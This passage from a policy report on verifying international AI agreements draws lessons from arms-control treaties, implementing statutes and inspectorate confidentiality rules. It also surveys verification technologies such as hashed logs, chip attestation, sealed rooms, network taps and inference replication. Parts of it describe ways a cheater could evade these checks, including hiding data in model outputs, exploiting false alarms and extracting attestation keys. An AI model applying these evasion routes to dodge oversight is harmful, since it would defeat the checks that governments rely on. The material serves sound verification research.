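New START had no such payload limit and required much less telemetry. The two sides exchanged recordings for equal numbers of launches, up to five each per year, and each side chose which of its own launches to include. American officials said they didn't need telemetry to verify the new limits. Russia was developing more new missiles than the United States at the time, so a full exchange would have required it to disclose more. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said that if the Americans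 wanted information about Russian offensive weapons, they should supply information about their missile defences.

Telemetry went from being partly encrypted to being almost fully shared, and then to being shared only as a small sample, depending on what the treaty limited and what each government had to lose. This is encouraging for utilisation logs, which, like telemetry, are not covered by any special secrecy statute. But a country that is training many more large models than another will probably object to equal rules on logs, as Russia objected to equal rules on telemetry.

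### Limits on publication and the end of the exchanges

The treaties let the two governments tell each other more than they told the public. Under START I, they could publish the data current at signing, but not exact site coordinates or diagrams unless they both agreed. Under New START, they exchanged a detailed database twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved or changed status. But New START was stricter about publishing the other side's data. Each country normally published only three totals for the other: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads counted on them, and launchers.

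In the last such exchange, with figures for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420, both under the treaty limit of 1,550. Outsiders could see that both countries claimed to comply but lacked the data to check. Members of an AI agreement could similarly publish a rounded national total of declared chips and share the figures for each site only with each other.

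Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia blocked their return. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, and parliament passed the necessary law within days. Russia stopped sending data and notifications under the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits and continue to warn of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

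The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data. It stopped providing its detailed database in March 2023, then telemetry and most notifications in June. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending the last American-Russian limits on deployed strategic warheads.

Domestic secrecy law played no visible part in Russia's suspension. Russia had supplied the data for twelve years, and its new law put a political decision into effect. When he announced the suspension, Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine to attack bomber bases. Declaring the locations of large data centres would raise the same fear of attack.

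American satellites could still count Russian missile silos and submarines after the exchanges ended, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check how many warheads a particular missile carried. AI verification would lose even more if a member stopped reporting, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing.

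## Passing a law that permits reporting and protects the data

Russia chose to stop its nuclear reports, but a government that wants to report may still lack the legal power to do so. Suppose the United States has joined an AI agreement and has to declare the covered run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 rented chips. Joining the agreement may not give it the power it needs to get the figures from the developer and the cloud provider, or give its officials the permission they need to send them abroad. It also may not settle who pays if the figures leak, which both companies will ask.

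### Whether a treaty is enough

In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), a Mexican man on death row in Texas relied on a judgment of the International Court of Justice. That court had found that the United States failed to tell him and 50 other Mexicans about their rights to consular help, and that each was entitled to a review of his case. President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the judgment. Texas refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas.

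The Court accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally. But it held that a treaty binds as domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and the country ratifies it on that basis. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the Court read as a promise of future action by the government and legislature. An AI treaty in which each member "undertakes to provide" a declaration would be open to the same reading.

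The Court also held that the President can't turn such a treaty into domestic law on his own, because that is Congress's job. He may still use powers he already has, such as his power under classification law to release the number of chips at a military site. But he couldn't use the treaty to override the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids officials to disclose company secrets unless the disclosure is "authorized by law".

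A self-executing treaty probably satisfies those words, because the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. But the Supreme Court has not settled the point. When it interpreted the words in 1979, it looked for authority granted by Congress, and only the Senate votes on a treaty. A treaty that needs an implementing statute and doesn't have one is unlikely to count. An executive agreement, which the President concludes without the Senate, is even less likely to count, because *Medellín* confined his power to make domestic law this way to a narrow practice of settling financial claims with other countries. A statute that approves the agreement and authorises the reports would satisfy the words.

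Writing "this article is self-executing" into the treaty may not remove the need for a statute. Sloss (2012) argues in *Executing Foster v. Neilson* that a treaty's text determines what the United States must do, but domestic law determines which part of the government must do it. If courts came to agree, the clause would have less effect. Even a self-executing treaty is generally thought unable to create crimes or spend money, so Congress would still have to legislate to punish a company that refused to report.

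Some countries need a statute to give any treaty effect in domestic law. A treaty does not change British law by itself, so Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996 before Britain joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### What the 1998 chemical weapons statute does

The United States ratified the same convention in April 1997 and owed its first declarations within weeks. It had no statute requiring chemical companies to report until October 1998, so it couldn't fully meet this obligation for eighteen months. That statute, the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998), is the closest American model for an AI reporting law, since it also takes private companies' data and gives it to foreign inspectors.

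Anyone in the United States who makes, processes, uses, imports or exports a covered chemical has to keep records and report to the government. The government may demand only what it reasonably needs to give the inspectorate the "minimum amount of information" that the convention requires. Officials therefore can't use the convention to justify collecting more.

Congress narrowed the reporting duty in places. The convention left its members to agree later on when a mixture was too dilute to report. Without waiting for them, Congress exempted any mixture with less than 10% of a chemical on the convention's second list or less than 80% of one on its third. An AI statute could also exempt small clusters, but the exemption would have to match the agreement or the United States would be in breach.

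The most useful sentence for a drafter is in section 404, which states that information "shall be disclosed or otherwise provided" to the inspectorate or other members in accordance with the convention. That sentence authorises officials to send a company's figures to The Hague. The same section exempts confidential business information from the Freedom of Information Act. An official who leaks this information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act.

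The protection has gaps. Congressional committees can ask for the data, though they may not share it unless another law allows them to. The government can also disclose data whenever it decides this is in the national interest. It normally has to give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if the company objects, but it can still disclose the data afterward.

#### Inspections and samples

Inspectors need either the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason", or a warrant, which the government must get from a judge. For a routine inspection, the judge issues an administrative warrant once the government shows that the plant is subject to inspection and that the inspectorate chose it by the agreed method. For a challenge inspection, which another member requests because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable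 cause.

The statute's procedure for challenge inspections fits the convention badly. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a challenge inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the inspected country can't refuse it. But an American judge might find that another government's suspicions don't amount to probable cause, and the statute also lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Neither decision would excuse the United States from its obligations under international law.

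Routine inspections have limits too. A judge can't issue a warrant for a plant that handles chemicals on the second or third list if the plant has already had two routine inspections that year. Nor can a judge issue one for most lower-risk plants once the country has had 20 routine inspections that year. Inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but staff of the environmental and workplace safety regulators may not join, so companies need not fear that an inspection will lead to a pollution fine.

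Samples that inspectors take in the United States under the Chemical Weapons Convention may not go to a laboratory abroad. This protects companies, because a sample can reveal a manufacturing process. But the convention provides for analysis in approved laboratories in different countries so that members don't have to rely on the host country's chemists. If every member copied the American rule, inspectors would be limited to laboratories in the country they were inspecting. Legislators drafting an AI statute will face demands for the same rule for code, weights and logs. The rule would do less harm in an AI agreement if inspectors had their own room and equipment inside the country and could send home the result of a check without the underlying data.

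#### Who pays for a leak

A company can sue the United States if an inspector takes or divulges its secrets. The company has to produce enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the government then has to disprove it. The government can't claim immunity. It can try to recover any damages it pays from the inspector's home country, if that country directed the inspector and refuses to pay.

Anyone responsible for a leak that the United States has had to pay for faces at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on American bank loans. Foreign companies that knowingly encouraged the leak face the same sanctions. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged it faces sanctions for at least five years, unless the President waives them. Congress also required the US government to refuse visas to the leaker's spouse and young children.

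The right to compensation is worth copying because it gives the company someone to sue in its own country, but it is slow. A company has to give a year's notice before it sues, and the court has to consider whether others developed the technology anyway within a reasonable time after the inspection. If an AI developer's training method leaked in January, three rivals might have developed it independently by the next January. The developer would then get little money for the valuable lead it had lost.

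### What the nuclear statute does differently

Under the Additional Protocol, a country gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about its nuclear activities and wider access to sites. The United States signed its own version in June 1998, although as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it didn't have to. Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006. President Bush divided the work among agencies by executive order in February 2008, and the protocol took effect in January 2009.

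The act exempts everything the government receives under the protocol from freedom of information requests, whether or not it is confidential business information. This is simpler and safer for companies than the 1998 rule. But the act doesn't provide compensation for leaks or make leaking a crime, so companies have to rely on general law. It also has no equivalent of the sentence that orders disclosure to the inspectorate, so officials rely on the President's general authority to "implement and carry out" the protocol. That is probably enough, but it leaves more room for argument.

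It handles urgent access better. When the protocol gives only two hours' notice, the government may enter without consent or a warrant if the Fourth Amendment permits. Otherwise a judge can grant a warrant on specific evidence of a false or incomplete report, or because the site was chosen under a neutral plan. An AI statute could use the neutral-plan ground for inspections triggered by automatic alarms. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose inspections triggered by anomalies in computing data, so that no government has to make an accusation. Under the 1998 statute's challenge procedure, an American judge would expect evidence from the country requesting the inspection, but an automatic alarm involves no requesting country.

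Congress was much stricter about military secrets in 2006. The declaration may not include any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, and the act permits no disclosure of classified information. Before inspectors can take environmental samples by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material, the President must find that the sampling will help the IAEA to detect secret activities in a country without nuclear weapons, and setting a good example does not count as help.

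These limits matter little to the IAEA, which doesn't need the protocol to determine whether the United States has nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with equal duties for the United States and China couldn't work this way. If Congress copied the ban on disclosing classified information, the national total would omit the 30,000 chips at a military site, and the verifier could no longer rule out a second run.

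The act also requires the President to give Congress a list of sites 60 days before the first declaration, and again before he adds or removes any. He must certify that every agency with a security interest in a site has examined it. Data centres need that review as well. But if the same delay applied to training runs, a developer would have to announce a run more than two months before it started. Congress could instead clear each site once, then let officials report runs there without notifying it again.

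### How the verifier protects what it receives

American law can do little to protect the data once they are in another country. The chemical weapons inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has its own detailed rules for confidential information, which it sorts into three levels according to the harm a leak would do (OPCW, 2017).

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples |
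|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some prejudice to a state, a company or the convention | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports; unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and test results; site plans; lists of customers with the amounts sold |

The state that supplies a declaration chooses its confidentiality level, but other members receive even a "Highly Protected" declaration if the convention entitles them to it.

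Every employee signs a secrecy agreement, and each job description specifies what its holder may see. A country receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential data about it. Inspectors may not record sensitive facts that are unrelated to compliance. The most sensitive papers can stay at the plant, where inspectors read them. That last rule would suit utilisation logs well, because logs that stay on site can't leak from headquarters.

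If a member alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general has to investigate, and he should report on his progress if he hasn't finished within three months. A special commission can hear disputes between members. The director-general can discipline serving staff under the organisation's employment rules. He can censure former staff in writing, bar them from working for the OPCW again, or withhold financial benefits such as those from its savings fund.

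Criminal prosecution is harder because the inspectorate's employees have immunity for their official acts. The 1998 American statute extends its confidentiality rules, with their five-year prison sentence, to these employees, but an American prosecutor needs the director-general in The Hague to waive their immunity. He can do so only for a serious breach, when he knows who was responsible and the leak has done damage. An AI agreement should require a waiver in such cases instead of leaving the decision to one official.

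The threat of dismissal, which OPCW inspectors face, would hardly deter an AI inspector from disclosing confidential data, because AI companies pay much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They raise this pay gap as a recruitment problem, but it also threatens confidentiality, because an inspector who has just seen how one company trains its models would be a very attractive hire for another. An AI inspectorate would need a waiting period before its staff could join a developer, and would have to pay them during it.

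The IAEA's founding statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn on the job. The standard text of the Additional Protocol also requires a "stringent regime" of protection, including employment conditions and procedures for handling breaches. The agency's governing board approves and reviews this regime. The agency has security markings too, but most of its detailed rules are internal, so outsiders will find them harder to judge than the OPCW's, and a company's lawyers will probably prefer the OPCW's rules as a model.

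### Documented leaks

The best-known leak from the OPCW exposed internal papers that questioned the official findings of its inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. Outside investigators interviewed 29 witnesses between July 2019 and February 2020 and examined electronic records. They found that two former officials had disclosed highly protected information to people who had no need to know it, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*.

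One of the two, Brendan Whelan, later challenged his censure, a mild penalty, at the International Labour Organization's tribunal. Transcend Media Service's *'Highly Protected'*, an article sympathetic to him, reports that the tribunal awarded him damages and told the OPCW to withdraw its decision.

The case is poor evidence about company data, since the officials disagreed with a finding about a war and had no trade secrets to sell. But it does show a conflict that an AI verifier would also face. Strict confidentiality protects companies, but it can also keep member governments from learning that the verifier's own experts disagree. Staff would have less reason to go to the press if a rule let them report such disagreements in confidence to all member governments.

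In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents some years earlier. A country that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare for their next visit. Iran accuses the agency of passing Iranian secrets to Israel, which the agency denies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That was a different inspectorate, but Chinese officials deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors will remember it.

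These cases mostly involved governments and political disputes, so they give little reason to think that inspectors regularly sell industrial secrets. But the public record may be incomplete, because the OPCW keeps its investigations confidential and a company that has lost a secret may not want its customers to know. Model weights and training methods would also be worth far more to a thief than most of what a chemical inspector sees.

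### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. In 1992 and 1993, government experts examined 21 possible ways to verify compliance, from satellite images to interviews at laboratories, and concluded that some would be useful. Negotiators then met 24 times between 1995 and 2001 to write a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. In March 2001 their chairman circulated a 210-page draft to settle the remaining disputes.

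In July the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol wouldn't catch cheats, because equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons and a small laboratory is easy to hide. He also said visits would endanger secret work on defence against biological weapons and the confidential business information of American drug and biotechnology companies. The administration also feared that the protocol would weaken existing export controls. Without American support, the negotiations collapsed.

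Supporters replied that the draft already protected companies because the host country could control what visitors saw during ordinary visits. Inspectors had also begun visiting American chemical plants under the 1998 statute. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Amy Smithson, an arms control analyst, were among those who criticised the rejection. Critics of the American position also said the visits were weak partly because American negotiators had worked to limit them.

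Proprietary information, which Wasil and colleagues cite as the reason for the rejection, was one reason but probably not the decisive one. If the administration had objected only to the risk for companies, it could have asked for stronger protection in the text, as the Senate and Congress had done with chemical weapons. Instead it argued that no protocol of this type would work, and better protection for trade secrets would not have addressed that objection. The concern about defence research was also real. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects, including one that had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and declarations might have exposed such work.

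Commercial secrecy may have mattered more at an earlier stage. The drug industry had opposed routine visits for years, and negotiators made the visits less intrusive partly to satisfy it. This change made it easier for the new administration to say that the protocol couldn't detect anything. A drafter of an AI agreement can make the same mistake by accepting each industry request for less disclosure without checking whether the verifier can still answer its questions with the remaining data.

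The comparison with biology is more encouraging for compute than for other parts of AI. A run on 100,000 chips needs a very large building and 70 megawatts, which are much harder to hide than a fermenter. A rule about what a model can do is closer to the biological case, because dangerous and harmless models can run on the same chips.

### When only a few companies report

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers several thousand industrial plants, so a country's total for a common chemical usually hides any one company's share. An American law on covered runs might apply to fewer than ten developers, in which case a promise to publish only totals would protect them very little.

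Statistical offices have a test for this. Suppose four developers have 100,000, 60,000, 8,000 and 2,000 chips, and the government publishes the total of 170,000. The second-largest developer subtracts its own 60,000 and knows that the largest has at most 110,000, which is only 10% too high. In general, if the total is T and the two largest figures are x₁ and x₂, the second company's estimate of x₁ is too high by

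T − x₁ − x₂

This is the sum of everyone else's chips. The office picks a percentage p and refuses to publish the total if that sum is less than p% of x₁. With p at 15, the other developers would need at least 15,000 chips between them. They have 10,000, so the total stays secret. Under a simpler rule that allows publication whenever three or more companies report, the office could have published it.

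The government could instead publish a range of 100,000 to 250,000 chips. After subtracting its own 60,000, the second developer would know only that the others have between 40,000 and 190,000. The verifier would still get the exact total in confidence.

Removing names doesn't help much either. The OPCW tries to store data in a form that doesn't identify the plant, but the only site in the country with 100,000 chips would be recognizable even under a code number. Even a list of which companies have reported can be revealing. The 1998 statute requires an annual report to Congress, partly unclassified, that names every company submitting data. If an AI law required the same, rivals would learn from a company's first appearance on the list that it had started a very large training run. The names should stay in the classified version until the model is public.

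### A checklist for an AI reporting statute

The table applies the provisions to the American run, with the developer and the cloud provider as separate companies. It assumes the agreement also requires a national total that includes military chips.

| Provision | Starting point | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | 1998 act, tied to what the agreement requires | The developer reports the start date and ranges for the run; the cloud provider reports its chips |
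| Permission to send the data abroad | 1998 act, section 404 | Names the verifier and each item, and lifts the Trade Secrets Act and other listed bars |
| Protection for those who report | Neither act; new | The provider can't be sued for breaking its contract with the developer |
| Exemption from public requests | 2006 act, for all information | Covers the chip ranges, and figures that officials work out themselves |
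| Use of the data | New, stricter than the 1998 act | Tax and competition authorities may not use the declaration against either company |
| Inspections | Consent, then a warrant; neutral criteria from the 2006 act | A judge can approve a visit after an automatic alarm about power use |
| Number of visits | Avoid the yearly limit in the 1998 act | The site could host four 90-day runs a year, and two visits would miss at least two |
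| Removal of data | Adapted from the 1998 rule on samples | Full logs, code and weights stay in the country; results of checks may leave |
| Military sites | Neither act; new | The President may include the 30,000 chips in the total without giving their location |
| Leaks | Compensation from the 1998 act, with a faster procedure | Either company can claim within weeks; officials face prison |
| Published figures | Statistical test for dominant companies | The public gets a wide range, the verifier gets the exact total |
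| Penalties | Much higher than in either act | See below |

Both acts fine a company up to $25,000 a day for obstructing access, or up to $2.25 million over 90 days. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs about $432 million, so a developer might treat the fine as a minor expense. A fine based on the cost of the run, or an order to stop it, would be harder to ignore.

The provider needs protection from lawsuits because it holds the utilisation logs but has promised the developer to keep them secret. The statute should also require the provider to tell the developer what it has reported. Otherwise the two companies might give the government different figures for the same run, and the verifier could mistake a bookkeeping error for cheating.

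Permission to disclose should depend on the verifier's conduct. Congress could let the President suspend transfers of company data if the verifier leaks the data and refuses to investigate, but require the President to tell the other members at once. Without these limits, a president who disliked the agreement could use a small leak as an excuse to stop all reporting.

The Senate can also approve the treaty on condition that the President doesn't complete ratification until the statute and its regulations are in force. This would delay US membership but avoid repeating the eighteen months after April 1997, when the United States had promised reports but had no law that let it collect them.

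## Designing verification that needs less disclosure

A reporting statute makes disclosure lawful, but a government may still not want a rival to have the data. The government can ask for checks that verify compliance while revealing less. Some of these checks need only satellites, inspectors and a locked room. Others depend on devices that, as of December 2026, are prototypes or unbuilt designs.

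### Checks that need no new technology

American satellites can photograph a 70-megawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, including its cooling plant and power lines, without any disclosure from China. Treaties call such methods national technical means. The nuclear treaties forbade each side from deliberately hiding things from them, and an AI agreement could do the same. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect outside observation to show the rough size of a state's computing and power infrastructure and help detect undeclared sites, but not to reliably show what the chips compute.

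Managed access, or inspection within agreed limits, lets inspectors get closer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover equipment, put papers away, log off computers and let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it covered is harmless.

In a data centre, staff could switch off the screens and cover the labels that name customers. Inspectors could then count the racks and choose 60 servers to open, without learning anything about the code. If the state had secretly removed the chips from 5% of the servers, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of opening at least one empty server (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

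Inspectors can also read utilisation logs on the owner's premises, as chemical weapons inspectors may do with the most sensitive papers. They compare a few days of logs with the declaration and leave with notes that both sides have seen. Although the logs stay on site, foreigners still read them, which many disclosure laws forbid.

| Method | What crosses the border | Law it avoids | Law that still applies |
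|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nothing from the observed state | The observed state's disclosure law | The observer's secrecy law, if it shares the images |
| Ranges and totals | Rounded figures | None for certain, but officials can clear them more easily | State secrecy and trade secrets law |
| Managed access | What inspectors see and note | Rules on sending documents abroad | Secrecy law for the site; search rules; export control if controlled technology is visible |
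| Records read on site | What inspectors remember and note | Rules on sending or storing copies abroad | State secrecy and trade secrets law; export control, if the logs contain controlled technology |

### Information barriers for nuclear material

Covering a weapon part was not enough to protect its design from nuclear inspectors, because their measurements can reveal it. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could check plutonium the two countries no longer needed for weapons, even while it still had the shape of a weapon part. The Atomic Energy Act protected the American designs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a second obstacle, because it forbids nuclear-weapon states to help countries without nuclear weapons make them, and many IAEA inspectors come from such countries.

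Engineers developed the information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only the answers to agreed questions. Host staff put a closed container into a shielded chamber, where detectors recorded its neutrons and gamma rays. A computer that the inspectors couldn't read compared the data with agreed limits. Green or red lights then indicated, for example, whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its amount exceeded a minimum. Afterwards the computer erased the data.

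American laboratories demonstrated such a system to Russian experts in August 2000, using a real weapon component. Russian scientists built their own version and showed it to American colleagues in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. Neither country signed the model agreement that the initiative had produced, so the equipment was never used in a routine inspection.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, tried the idea. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a mock warhead, and British experts played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The two countries also built an information barrier together, and in 2010 they switched roles for an exercise in Britain.

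The hardest part of such work is making a box that both sides can trust. A box supplied by the host may show a green light whatever is inside the container, and one supplied by the inspectors may secretly store the measurements. The two sides can build several identical boxes and randomly choose one to use and another to take apart, but taking apart a modern chip doesn't show everything it can do. Naci Cankaya, an engineer who designs AI verification systems, says in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) that three decades of nuclear research produced mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks. AI verification requires far more complicated calculations than weighing plutonium.

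### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret measurement. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the host sends a beam of neutrons through a warhead onto three detectors. A genuine warhead lets 300, 700 and 500 neutrons through, and these numbers are secret. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with 700, 300 and 500 counts. After the test, each detector reads 1,000, so the inspector learns only that the object matches a genuine warhead.

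A fake that lets 300, 400 and 500 neutrons through would leave the second detector at 700. The host could hide this by loading that detector with 600 counts instead of 300. To prevent this, the inspector also brings a reference warhead, such as one from a missile she picked herself at a base. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and she tosses a coin to decide which set goes with which object. If the set rigged for the fake ends up on the real warhead, its second detector reads 1,300. The host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten rounds.

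Counts vary by chance, typically by about 32 either way when the average is 1,000. A reading of 700 is therefore clear evidence that the two objects differ, while a reading of 980 is within the normal variation. The host lets the preloaded counts vary in the same way so that the scatter doesn't reveal the secret either. However, a failed test does reveal where the objects differ, so a host that made an honest mistake with the preload could expose real design data.

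In 2016, physicists at Princeton used the neutron method to tell apart patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. In 2018, a group at MIT used a related gamma-ray method to detect substitutions in mock warheads that contained depleted uranium. Neither experiment used a real warhead. The approach also needs a genuine object for comparison, which is a problem for AI agreements because no single training run can represent every run that an agreement allows.

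### Sealing the logs and opening a few

A developer can keep its logs and still show that it hasn't rewritten them. It puts each day's log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits, and sends the string to the verifier. Changing one character in the log produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the log from the string. If the verifier later asks to see the log for 14 March and hashing that log doesn't produce the string sent that day, someone has changed the log.

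A hash hides a record only if outsiders can't guess its contents. If the record contains nothing except a chip count between 80,000 and 120,000, the verifier can hash all 40,001 possibilities in moments and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer has to add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

The verifier needs to open only a sample. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one false record is

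1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability, however large the data centre is. A hidden covered run would take up a much larger share. In the worked example, it would need 1.2 million of the site's 9 million chip-days even at the chips' theoretical peak. If each record covers the same amount of chip time, 22 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the run's records.

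All of this assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. The hash shows that the log hasn't changed since March, but the developer may have written a false log in March. The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of what the chips did.

### Statements signed by the chip

The chip itself can provide evidence. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which cloud companies sell to hide customers' data. Such a chip also holds a secret key that it can use to sign a statement of what software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The verifier receives the chip's identity, a hash of the software and the signature, and compares the hash with that of an approved program.

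Attestation is only as reliable as the chip's security against its owner, which may be the state under inspection. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracts signing keys from current Intel and AMD server processors when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips normally relies on one of those processors in the same server.

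Governments also distrust foreign manufacturers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, but they warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Harack and colleagues say that new functions inside AI chips would take several years to spread, and that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

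### Sealed rooms that release a verdict

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. The developer submits code or data that match its earlier hashes. Programs that both sides have examined then test the submission, and only the result leaves the data centre.

The location of the neutral data centre matters a great deal for disclosure law. If it is in Switzerland, the developer has to send its code and perhaps its weights abroad, and encryption may not remove the need for an export licence. American rules exempt some transfers of encrypted, unclassified technology, but the exemption doesn't cover deliberate storage in China, and it isn't clear whether it covers data that a machine abroad will decrypt and use.

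Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes running checks in a room inside the data centre under inspection, so the confidential data never leave the building. The room would hold at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would run the same check. A result would leave the room only if their results match, and the host would see a copy of everything that goes out.

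The copying needs no trusted electronics. An optical splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, divides the light so that both sides receive the same signal, and an inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope. But the verifier's own machines would handle weights and customer data a few metres from the host's, and Cankaya accepts that even a few leaked bits could matter. Putting a room in every data centre would also create many places to guard. His text is a working draft, and he asks readers to find its mistakes.

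### Taps and repeated calculations

The verifier still needs a trustworthy record of what to test in the sealed room. Cankaya and colleagues propose to get it from the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A gateway on each cable would hash all incoming and outgoing data and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would keep the original data. The verifier could later pick some hashes, and the operator would have to bring the matching data to the sealed room for inspection.

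Anyone can hide messages in normal-looking traffic, so the gateway also evens out the traffic's timing and overwrites the parts of each data packet that the sender can choose freely. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a cheating operator could still hide some information in a model's ordinary answers, which they consider the largest remaining gap.

They have not built the gateway. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of what a typical data centre link carries, but other groups have built some of the components to run at full speed. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

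#### What the 2025 tests found

Once the data are in the room, the computers there have to repeat the calculation and compare the answers. Getting the answers to match is difficult because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had the provider and the verifier use the same starting number for the random choices. More than 98% of the tokens then matched exactly, and the rest usually differed only among two or three alternatives.

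They tested three open models on 2,000 prompts, with about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but ran on different hardware, while others contained a deliberate change, such as a compressed copy of the model that costs less to run. The method separated the heavily compressed copy from the honest model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler kind of compression typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider does no extra computing, because the answers themselves are the evidence, and the verifier can check a finished answer faster than the provider wrote it.

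A second version of the method also records a small summary of the model's internal state. This version recognised the compressed copy from two tokens, but the provider has to store and hand over up to about seven bytes per token.

On the largest of the three models, the simple version couldn't reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words, or a rare fault in that choice, when honest results from several types of hardware were pooled. It could detect them when both sides used the same hardware, and other ways of combining the scores also helped.

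Karvonen and colleagues measured these results at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is low for a company checking its cloud provider but high for a treaty. At that rate, 3,200 checks of an honest state would produce about 32 false alarms. If 0.1% of the records were false, only about three of the alarms would be genuine. Longer samples should reduce the false alarms, but nobody has shown by how much on a national fleet of chips. A commenter on Cankaya's draft points out that a cheater could hide among the false alarms and let the verifier get used to ignoring them.

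Repeating the computation exactly would remove most of the noise. Cankaya says this is possible if the operator records the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. The same critic eventually accepted this for answering users' requests but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it.

#### Proofs without a trusted room

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the room by letting the developer prove mathematically that a declared model produced a given answer. These proofs are slow, however. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. From the same published measurement, Cankaya estimates that proving the finished answer in a single pass, instead of token by token, would take 13 minutes on one processor.

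By his figures, 100 processors in a fleet of 200,000 could prove enough answers in a day to show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need 1,000 processors for the same assurance. These estimates extrapolate from one small model. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the proofs describe a close copy of the chips' calculation.

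#### From paper to hardware

Two groups were building test systems in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs H100 servers that a government-funded team attacks, with a promise to publish failures as well as successes. Amodo, a hardware firm that would gain from more such work, reports no results from either system.

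| Design | What leaves the country | Permission it can avoid | Permission it still needs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | Hashes | Sending the logs abroad | Sending hashes; showing inspectors the opened logs | Ordinary software |
| Attestation | Chip identity, software hash, signature | Disclosing code and weights | Disclosing which chips ran what, and when | On sale, but weak against the machine's owner |
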